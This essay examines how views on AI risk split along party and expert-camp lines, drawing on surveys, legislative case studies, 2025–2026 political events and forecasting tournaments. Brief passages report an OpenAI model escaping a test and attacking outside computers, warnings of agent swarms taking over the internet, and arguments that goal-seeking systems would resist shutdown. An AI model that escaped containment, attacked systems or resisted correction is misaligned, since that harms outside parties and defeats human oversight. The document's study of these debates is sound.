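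It is usually hard to tell whether a Republican who agrees with Republican leaders is following the party or has conservative views. Donald Trump's first campaign was unusual in that he took both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could truthfully attribute either position to him. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they surveyed 1,300 Americans, randomly assigned to three groups. One group read that Trump held a liberal position, such as support for raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour, and then said whether they supported it too. Another group read about his conservative positions, and a control group answered the questions without any mention of him.

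Many people moved towards whichever position they read that Trump held. Those most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of him and people who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideological principle does.

Most of these results are also consistent with people using Trump's position as a shortcut for judging a policy. People who know little have the most to learn from a cue, and people who approve of Trump have the most reason to trust his judgement. The behaviour of the self-described conservatives is harder to explain this way, because someone who uses Trump as a guide to conservative policy should hesitate when he recommends a liberal one. However, they may not have known that the policy was liberal.

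Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether party loyalty also makes people unreceptive to arguments, which would make it more damaging to public debate. Their study, *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Their participants were more than 5,000 people who had voted for their own party's candidate, Trump or Joe Biden, in 2020. Each gave an opinion on five issues after seeing their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither.

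In one case, Republicans read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques. Suppose the argument alone moves people 6 points against waterboarding on a 100-point scale, and Trump's endorsement alone moves them 10 points in favour. If people weigh the two as separate pieces of evidence, those who see both should end up about 4 points more favourable than those who see neither. If loyalty makes them ignore the argument, the difference should be 10 points.

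The results matched the first pattern. The leaders' positions did influence people, but the arguments moved them about as much whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. In the MIT IDE article *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand and Tappin add that this held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same result.

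This does not rule out an effect of loyalty, since a person can be influenced by loyalty and still find an argument convincing. Nor does it mean that arguments influence people more than cues do. In Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot propositions, a party's endorsement moved people more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Participants in the 2023 study also saw their leader's position without the leader's reasons for it. Outside an experiment, a president gives reasons, friendly commentators repeat them, and supporters may never come across the opposing arguments.

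### The climate precedent

Climate change was once much less partisan. As a Republican candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to use the power of the White House against the greenhouse effect. In Gallup polls that Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright analysed, about half of each party's supporters thought in 1997 that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans.

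In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula propose that Republican voters may have learned which side of the climate change debate they were on by watching Democrats. In decades of American news coverage, they found many more messages from Democratic leaders, mostly in favour of action, than denials from Republican leaders. Increases in the Democratic messages also tended to come before increases in Republican scepticism. Their proposal differs from a common explanation, which is that fossil fuel companies and conservative politicians persuaded Republican voters to doubt the science.

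Timing alone can't prove this. Democrats talked more about the climate when treaties and new regulations were under discussion, so Republicans may have been reacting to the prospect of regulation rather than to what Democrats said. Both explanations could be true, because conservative commentators could have used Democratic speeches to make their case.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about how people react to the other party's positions. Stephen Nicholson found in 2012 that people moved away from a position when they learned that the opposing party's leader held it, while learning their own leader's position had little effect. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that people took the other side's position into account and became more moderate when they knew their own party's view and could answer on a scale instead of just for or against. If a prominent Democrat made AI risk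 a signature cause, Republican voters' reactions might therefore depend on what their own leaders had already told them.

### How four AI laws became partisan, or didn't

Politicians also need to work out which side they are on. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when legislators had few party cues on AI. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and tracked four pieces of legislation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings, speeches and votes. They argue that a new issue can turn partisan because of how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, or which policy area the issue falls into.

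Idaho's law concerned software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. Opponents replied that it was not, or that the bias was a theoretical problem compared with the unfairness of the existing bail system. The bill's Republican sponsor then shifted the emphasis to transparency, arguing that people needed to see inside the "black box". He agreed to drop a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

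A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews, and it passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment added a reporting requirement. Companies that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment set no penalty for failing to report, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. In the survey, 67 per cent of Democratic legislators preferred formal government regulation of AI to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

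Two Colorado bills show how much the participants in a debate can affect whether it divides the parties. When the legislature debated the use of AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI. This bill won some Republican votes even though it was stricter.

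The survey gives the clearest evidence about policy areas. It asked legislators whether the risks of particular uses of AI outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats saying risks outweigh benefits | Republicans saying risks outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
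| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The parties were far apart on weapons and policing, which they had argued about long before AI, and close on recommendations and self-driving vehicles.

Because AI can fall under many policy areas, advocates have some choice about which one to fight in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the politicians, officials, lobbyists and experts who deal with a subject such as education or criminal justice, together with their usual ways of thinking about it. The Colorado bill covered the use of facial recognition in schools as well as by the police, so legislators did not treat it purely as a crime bill. In Idaho, a civil liberties campaigner described how the state's use of algorithms in a public health insurance programme had led to a lawsuit. This account helped turn a dispute about bail into one about how government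 should use technology.

Businesses can also disrupt the expected party sides. A trade association for companies that insure bail bonds helped draft the Idaho bill, because software that let more defendants go home without bail threatened its members' income. Republican legislators are often reluctant to regulate business, but here an established industry was asking for regulation.

The survey is much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of states. The researchers invited 7,355 legislators, and about 2 per cent took part, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of 17 points for the 33-point gap on policing, so a real difference is likely, though its size is uncertain. The apparent agreement on recommendations is less certain, because the 5-point gap has a margin of 18 points and the true gap could be more than 20.

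With the four cases, the problem is that several things changed at once. The later Illinois amendment brought in race as well as a stricter tool, and the two Colorado bills differed in their subject, their witnesses and their connection to racial discrimination. All four measures also became law, so the study can't show how often party conflict defeats a bill. It shows how a debate can turn partisan more clearly than it shows which cause matters most.

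Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one. Both parties could vote for it and then fight over every later amendment.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A larger survey shows that the gap between parties can narrow when a major event arrives before strong party cues. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, which halved the party gap from 32 points to 16. Over the same year, the share of all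 officials expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

Officials in both parties seem to have reacted to the same news, although other events that year may have contributed. They may also have been inclined to look for guidance, since 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. As in the state legislatures, they agreed more readily that something should be done than on what to do. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's effects, but Democrats gave more support to many specific policies, including rules to make AI systems safe.

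### Cues from Washington, 2025–2026

By the time Trump returned to office in January 2025, the parties' leaders had begun to take sides. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump revoked a Biden order on AI oversight, and that six months later his administration published a plan to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. In September 2025, Trump praised the technology executives at his table and said he was making it easy for them to get electricity (Trump, 2025, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders*).

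Trump's later signals were less consistent. In May 2026 he called off a new AI order hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). Fortune's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) says technology billionaires changed his mind, although much of his movement favoured regulation. In June he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. That month his administration also banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears about their cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked outside computers, Trump said "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*,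 2026).

Company leaders also disagreed. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes three rival proposals from the same month. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body to test models under federal supervision. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that openly available models would help defenders against cyberattacks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In August, Senate Democrats attacked Trump's approach as "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). A Democratic voter could learn from this criticism that Trump was handling AI badly, but not how dangerous AI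 was.

The dispute became much sharper on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when Amodei published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked companies to slow down together, and called for safety standards agreed among democratic governments and negotiations with countries such as China. He said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns, and Garekar reports that Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported him.

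Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and technology investor, told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission and suggested that they feared lawsuits. On 14 September Trump called the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call with Huang. He also claimed that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

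The three messages in these replies were that the danger was exaggerated, that the companies had selfish motives, and that China would benefit from a slowdown. Republican voters could accept the claim about China and still fear AI, and they may have found even that claim unpersuasive. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that in April most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

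Republicans also heard other views from their own side. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a survey that tested voters' agreement with quotations from several public figures. Forty-four per cent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people and enriches an elite. Voters agreed least with a quotation from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The quotations differed in content as well as speaker, so the results can't show how much each affected agreement. They do show that a Republican politician can criticise AI in terms that many voters accept.

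AI companies and investors have also tried to influence the parties with money. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups back Republicans and Democrats. If they succeed, each party will contain politicians on both sides of the issue, which could slow the sorting of voters by party. But donations are weak evidence about public opinion. Voters may not know who paid for an advertisement, and an advertisement paid for by an AI group need not mention AI.

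### Did the cues move opinion?

Views of some AI companies have already become more partisan. In the Axios Harris poll on company reputations, Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did, and two years later they rated it 12 points higher. Axios (2026) adds that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, and that 44 per cent of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats.

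One would expect this pattern if voters were reacting to a Republican president who praised the industry. Anthropic is a partial test of that explanation, because it had quarrelled with Trump over military uses of its models, and he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Its party gap was only 1 point. Republicans may have rated it lower because of the quarrel, or the people who rated it may have known less about it. The Washington Times notes that Anthropic first appeared in the poll in 2026, so there is no earlier score to help decide between the two. Some of the other gaps may also have little to do with AI. Meta and X are social media companies, and Democrats have other reasons to dislike X's owner, Elon Musk.

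Republicans moved away from Trump on regulation for part of 2026. The share who wanted more regulation rose by 5 points between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys, while Trump called off one order and signed another that made reviews voluntary. Democrats moved in the same direction, which suggests that events affected both parties more than cues did, or that few people had noticed the cues.

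Many Republicans had probably not registered Trump's position on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll with no named sponsor, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump had called the fears about AI a hoax. Only 42 per cent of Republicans thought he put innovation ahead of safety in AI, while 28 per cent thought he put safety first and 30 per cent were unsure. In Zaller's terms, most Republicans had not received the cue, so it could hardly have changed their minds. When asked for their own priority, 73 per cent chose safety and 18 per cent innovation.

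Polls from before and after September can't show whether Republicans followed Trump, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within about a week. Researchers could get better evidence with Lenz's method, interviewing the same people before and after a cue and asking each time what they thought of AI and where they believed Trump stood. If Republicans who had learned his position became less worried while those who had not learned it stayed the same, that would be evidence of following. Annenberg already has some of the data, since most of its summer respondents had also answered in the spring. Even with such data, people who notice a president's position may differ in other ways from people who don't.

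An experiment would avoid that problem. Barber and Pope's design can now work for AI, because researchers could truthfully tell some Republicans that Trump was "looking at controls" and others that he had called the warnings a hoax. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, used a related design, randomly varying both the content of a message and its source. Their messages concerned racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, so researchers have yet to apply the method to loss of control.

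Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to want developers to moderate what AI systems produce. This matches what those parties' leaders say, and the researchers suggest that voters take cues from their leaders. But people may also join the Greens or the Democrats because they already favour this kind of moderation. German parties govern in coalitions, so a German voter may hear leaders from rival parties defend the same AI policy.

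### Neither party owns the issue

Political scientists say that a party owns an issue when voters trust that party more than its rivals to handle it. By this measure, neither party owned AI yet in autumn 2026. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, the Democrats led the Republicans on trust to handle AI by 2 points, within the margin of error, and the largest group trusted neither party. Labow adds that 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling AI.

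Many Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of him as president but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, while 42 per cent were unsure and 18 per cent disapproved. Democrats were far more certain, with 86 per cent disapproving of the policy. But 95 per cent disapproved of him as president, so their answers may have had little to do with AI.

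When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to compare Trump with Kamala Harris, more answered "about the same" on AI regulation than on any other policy area. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 22 per cent gave that answer.

Either party could therefore still win the issue by making AI safety its own cause. That would be risky for people who want lasting rules. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, a Democratic campaign on AI risk could give Republican voters a reason to doubt a danger that most of them now take seriously. A Republican campaign against the AI companies might do the same to Democrats.

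## Group identity among AI experts

Most voters have to take somebody else's word about AI. People who build and study AI systems can check more for themselves, so their views might depend less on which group they belong to. There are also reasons to expect their views to depend on it more. In Kahan's climate study, the people who knew the most science were the most divided, and an AI researcher's friends, employer and reputation may all be tied to the same camp.

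### What judges can resist

The clearest test of whether training protects people from group loyalty comes from law. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, asked American judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to decide two imaginary cases. In one, the law forbade leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers helping people who crossed the border illegally, while the other half read that they were workers building a fence to keep such people out.

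The public's verdicts depended heavily on who had left the containers, although this has no bearing on whether a container is debris. Among hierarchical individualists, 77 per cent found against the aid workers and 41 per cent against the builders. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52 and 74 per cent. The second case concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre that either supported or opposed abortion. The table shows how much more likely people were, across both cases, to find that the defendant had broken the law when that verdict suited their values.

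| Group | Number of people | Effect of a congenial verdict | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 points | ±6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 points | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 points | ±14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 points | ±12 |

When the judges rated the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana, they divided along cultural lines much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that training gives people a kind of perception that works only inside their profession. A chess master recognises a strong position because she has seen thousands of others, and a judge recognises which facts matter to a statute, but neither skill helps them judge the risks of climate change.

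The results don't rule out a small bias among judges. They were 20 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, but less than three times as likely as if they had a 5-point bias. The judges were also volunteers deciding cases with nothing at stake, and the researchers had chosen questions on which politics was plainly irrelevant. In an earlier study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, judges' opinions on whether the death penalty was constitutional did follow their politics. Kahan and colleagues do not count that as bias, because answering a constitutional question partly means making a value judgement.

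They suggest, cautiously, that climate scientists probably resist group loyalty on questions in their own field, although they tested no scientists. The idea is harder to extend to forecasts of AI catastrophe. A researcher who predicts that a new training method will work finds out within weeks, and after some years may become good at making such predictions. But nobody has seen superintelligence built even once, so nobody has learned from experience which warning signs matter. Lawyers also broadly agree on which considerations are relevant, whereas AI experts do not. Some treat a theoretical argument about how goal-seeking machines would behave as strong evidence, and others give it almost no weight.

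A machine-learning researcher who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 may therefore be more like a judge rating the danger of climate change than a judge reading a statute. If so, her expertise gives less assurance that she is unbiased than it would on a technical question, though this doesn't show that she is biased.

"Superforecasters" are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, but most evidence of their skill comes from political questions that were settled within two years, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while AI specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' was further off.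 However, one mathematics contest is weak evidence about which group is right on extinction.

### Four camps

People who worry about losing control of AI start from what a very capable system could do. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so one that pursued a goal nobody intended would have reason to resist correction. Developers can't yet reliably give a system the goals they want or confirm that it has them. If the system were also better than people at planning and persuasion, people might be unable to recover from the first serious mistake, and by the time they had proof of the danger it would be too late to act.

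Experts who focus on present harms are concerned with people AI has already hurt, for example when an automated system denied them a job or a loan, or lengthened their prison sentence. Such harms fall mostly on people with little power and reflect prejudices and inequalities that existed before the software. These experts hold companies responsible for what they build now. They argue that talk of machines with a will of their own makes the technology sound more impressive than it is and draws attention away from the people who profit from it.

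The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades because organisations had to reorganise around them. A hospital or a power company will not hand over critical decisions to a system just because it scores well on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they favour making it more resilient rather than imposing drastic restrictions, which could concentrate power in a few hands.

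Supporters of acceleration point out that delay has victims too. If AI would have found a cure in 2030 and regulation puts it off until 2035, people die in between. Marc Andreessen made this argument in a 2023 manifesto and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. Many accelerationists also suspect that safety rules will protect large companies from smaller rivals, or hand the lead to China.

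These positions differ over how likely a catastrophe is, how fast AI will spread, whose suffering should come first and what is lost through caution, so they can't be placed on a single scale from calm to alarmed. Someone could think AI is a normal technology and still be angry about its present harms, as Narayanan and Kapoor often are about products that companies oversell.

### Near-term and long-term AI

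The dispute between the first two camps predates ChatGPT. Baum (2018) called them "futurists" and "presentists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. Futurists wanted to focus on radically transformative AI that might arrive later, and presentists on AI that already existed or soon would.

Baum traces the split to failed predictions by some of AI's founders that machines would soon think like people. Afterwards, most researchers turned to narrow tasks, and many avoided the subject of human-level AI for fear of losing respectability. Dismissing speculation about the distant future became part of being a serious scientist. This group norm could persist among researchers after the evidence that justified it had changed.

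Yet the two factions share a moral premise. Opponents of racial bias in sentencing software believe that all lives matter equally. Many futurists agree, and add that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so an event that ended humanity would matter more than almost anything happening today. Baum acknowledges that this can seem harsh to people who are suffering now.

Baum proposed dividing experts instead into "intellectualists", who think AI is worth developing for its own sake, and "societalists", who think its effects on society should decide how people develop it. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together to persuade more researchers to care about the consequences of their work, solve technical problems that affect both present and future systems, and build expertise in government. As an example of the technical work, Baum cited a 2016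 paper on preventing accidents whose lead author was Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. According to Amodei, people in both factions praised it.

Tajfel's experiments suggest a weakness in the proposal. New labels may only move people's favouritism to the new boundary, with intellectualists as the new opponents. Baum even rewrote a presentist's newspaper article so that it attacked the celebration of AI as a pure intellectual achievement. The division between societalists and intellectualists also fits the present dispute poorly. Accelerationists say they want to cure diseases and end poverty, and the heads of the leading AI companies say they want to benefit humanity, so nearly everybody would claim to be a societalist. The joint projects are the stronger part of the paper, and they don't depend on the labels.

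Five years later the argument was more bitter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Many researchers who studied bias and discrimination were dismayed that the letter gave so much attention to speculative dangers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes each side's complaints about the other, using the deliberately stereotyped names "Ethics" and "Alignment".

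The AI ethics camp accused the alignment camp of drawing money, students and politicians away from people whom AI was already harming. It also saw the alignment camp as a group of mostly well-educated white men from similar backgrounds who mistook their own priorities for humanity's interests. The alignment camp complained that the ethics camp answered its arguments with insults such as "fearmongering" and tried to discredit it by linking it to eugenics. The alignment camp also compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

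Bristow and colleagues call the split between Alignment and Ethics a false binary, but they acknowledge that the two sides disagree. The root disagreement is over whether anyone could build an AI system that people would be wholly unable to control. The two sides also differ in values, because Alignment tends to count the total number of people affected while Ethics gives priority to those who are worst off. Their manners cause trouble too. The first version of the paper, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), mentions people from Alignment who went to Ethics conferences and asked bluntly why others dismissed the danger of rogue AI. Some of the people they asked felt interrogated.

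They consider the split false because so many people fit neither stereotype. Neither side trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and both support many of the same rules. Both the political left and right include people who take loss of control of AI seriously and people who do not. This mix makes conflict less likely to escalate, because each side has members who can explain the other side's views, or whose agreement with an opponent is surprising enough to persuade people.

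The paper is a careful description, but it relies on published arguments and conversations rather than a survey, so it can't show how many researchers hold the mixed views it describes. Its first version claimed that most people in the field supported building bridges but gave no count.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers can test one of the complaints. In a 2016 newspaper article that Baum quotes, Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Gary Marcus made a similar charge during the dispute in September 2026. If they are right, people who hear more about extinction should become less concerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs.

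Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already worried them much more than extinction did.

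This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one AI risk. But Ethics mostly objected that the two causes compete for money and legislators' time. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on rogue AI can't spend the same million on research into biased hiring software, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of afternoons. People reading a few headlines in a survey didn't have to give anything up, so the experiments can't show whether this competition happens. That would take records of grants, hearings and laws from before and after 2023. Alarm about extinction could also bring in new donors and politicians, and present harms might then gain funding while receiving a smaller share of the total.

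### Knowing the arguments and worrying about them

People worried about AI risk often suspect that sceptical experts haven't read the arguments. Field tried to measure this by emailing 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning. About 10 per cent replied, giving a sample of 111. Two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

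Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. They then rated nine statements about AI, and Field found that beliefs tended to form two clusters. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and researchers ought to be concerned.

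Field describes these as two worldviews into which experts cluster, but the analysis grouped statements rather than respondents. Weak to moderate correlations between answers would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes, with most somewhere in the middle. Testing whether there are two camps would require a method that groups respondents, such as the latent class analysis Magistro used on the public.

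The answers suggest a good deal of overlap. In the results table, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78 per cent), and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent can think that people generally overstate it and still want researchers to work on it.

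Experts who knew the safety literature less well tended to be less worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement, and recommends teaching the basic concepts. But the correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers and has several possible explanations.

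Learning the arguments for AI risk may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and those who find it unconvincing are likely to stop. The strongest believers may then take jobs in AI safety, where they learn the vocabulary as part of the work. Sceptics who studied the arguments and rejected them have little reason to join the field or, perhaps, to answer a survey about it. A term such as "instrumental convergence" also comes from a particular community, so whether someone knows it depends partly on whom they talk to. A correlation between knowing such terms and worrying about AI could therefore reflect group membership.

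A rough calculation shows that selection could produce most of the result if the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample chose their careers because they were worried. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. Suppose that they also scored two points higher on the familiarity scale, which ran from 0 to 4, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. The whole sample would then show a correlation of about −0.19, even if knowing the concept made no difference within either group.

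Field's experiment also gives little support to the idea that information alone would change minds. Participants read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the sample was too small to tell whether any passage had an effect. A short excerpt may be too little to change an expert's mind. A better test would give sceptics months to study the arguments and well-informed opponents to answer their questions.

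### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran something close to that test. Its 2022 tournament had already brought AI specialists and superforecasters together. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but neither group persuaded the other much. Critics replied that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and had a dozen other subjects to discuss.

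In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people, whom the institute expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

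The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on the danger. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views and looked for questions that might change either of their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
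|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

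Little of the small convergence in the first two rows came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose, but their average fell slightly. Yet by the end each side could describe the other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues treat as moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persisted because of ignorance or misunderstanding.

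This outcome is common when scholars work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had tried it. About 34 per cent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent gave complicated answers. Many came away with a clearer idea of when each theory applied.

### What explained the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of AI risk the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, knowing the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

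That seems disappointing for 250 suggested cruxes, but the averages hide larger possible changes. A rational forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average, because then she should be more worried already. Her possible rises and falls, weighted by probability, must balance. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly strong crux with a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the chance of some alarming event at 20 per cent. If the event happens, her estimate rises to 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.4 per cent, which still averages 1 per cent (0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1). The event would more than triple her estimate but leave it far below 20 per cent.

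The two sides also differed on what would change their minds. For the concerned, progress in alignment research would do most. Sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies, or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The incidents of July 2026, in which models attacked outside computers, are closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, although breaking into a computer falls short of an AI system copying itself and evading shutdown. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people again.

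Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both sides thought AI would very probably surpass people at most thinking tasks this century. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when many large mammals disappeared after humans reached new continents.

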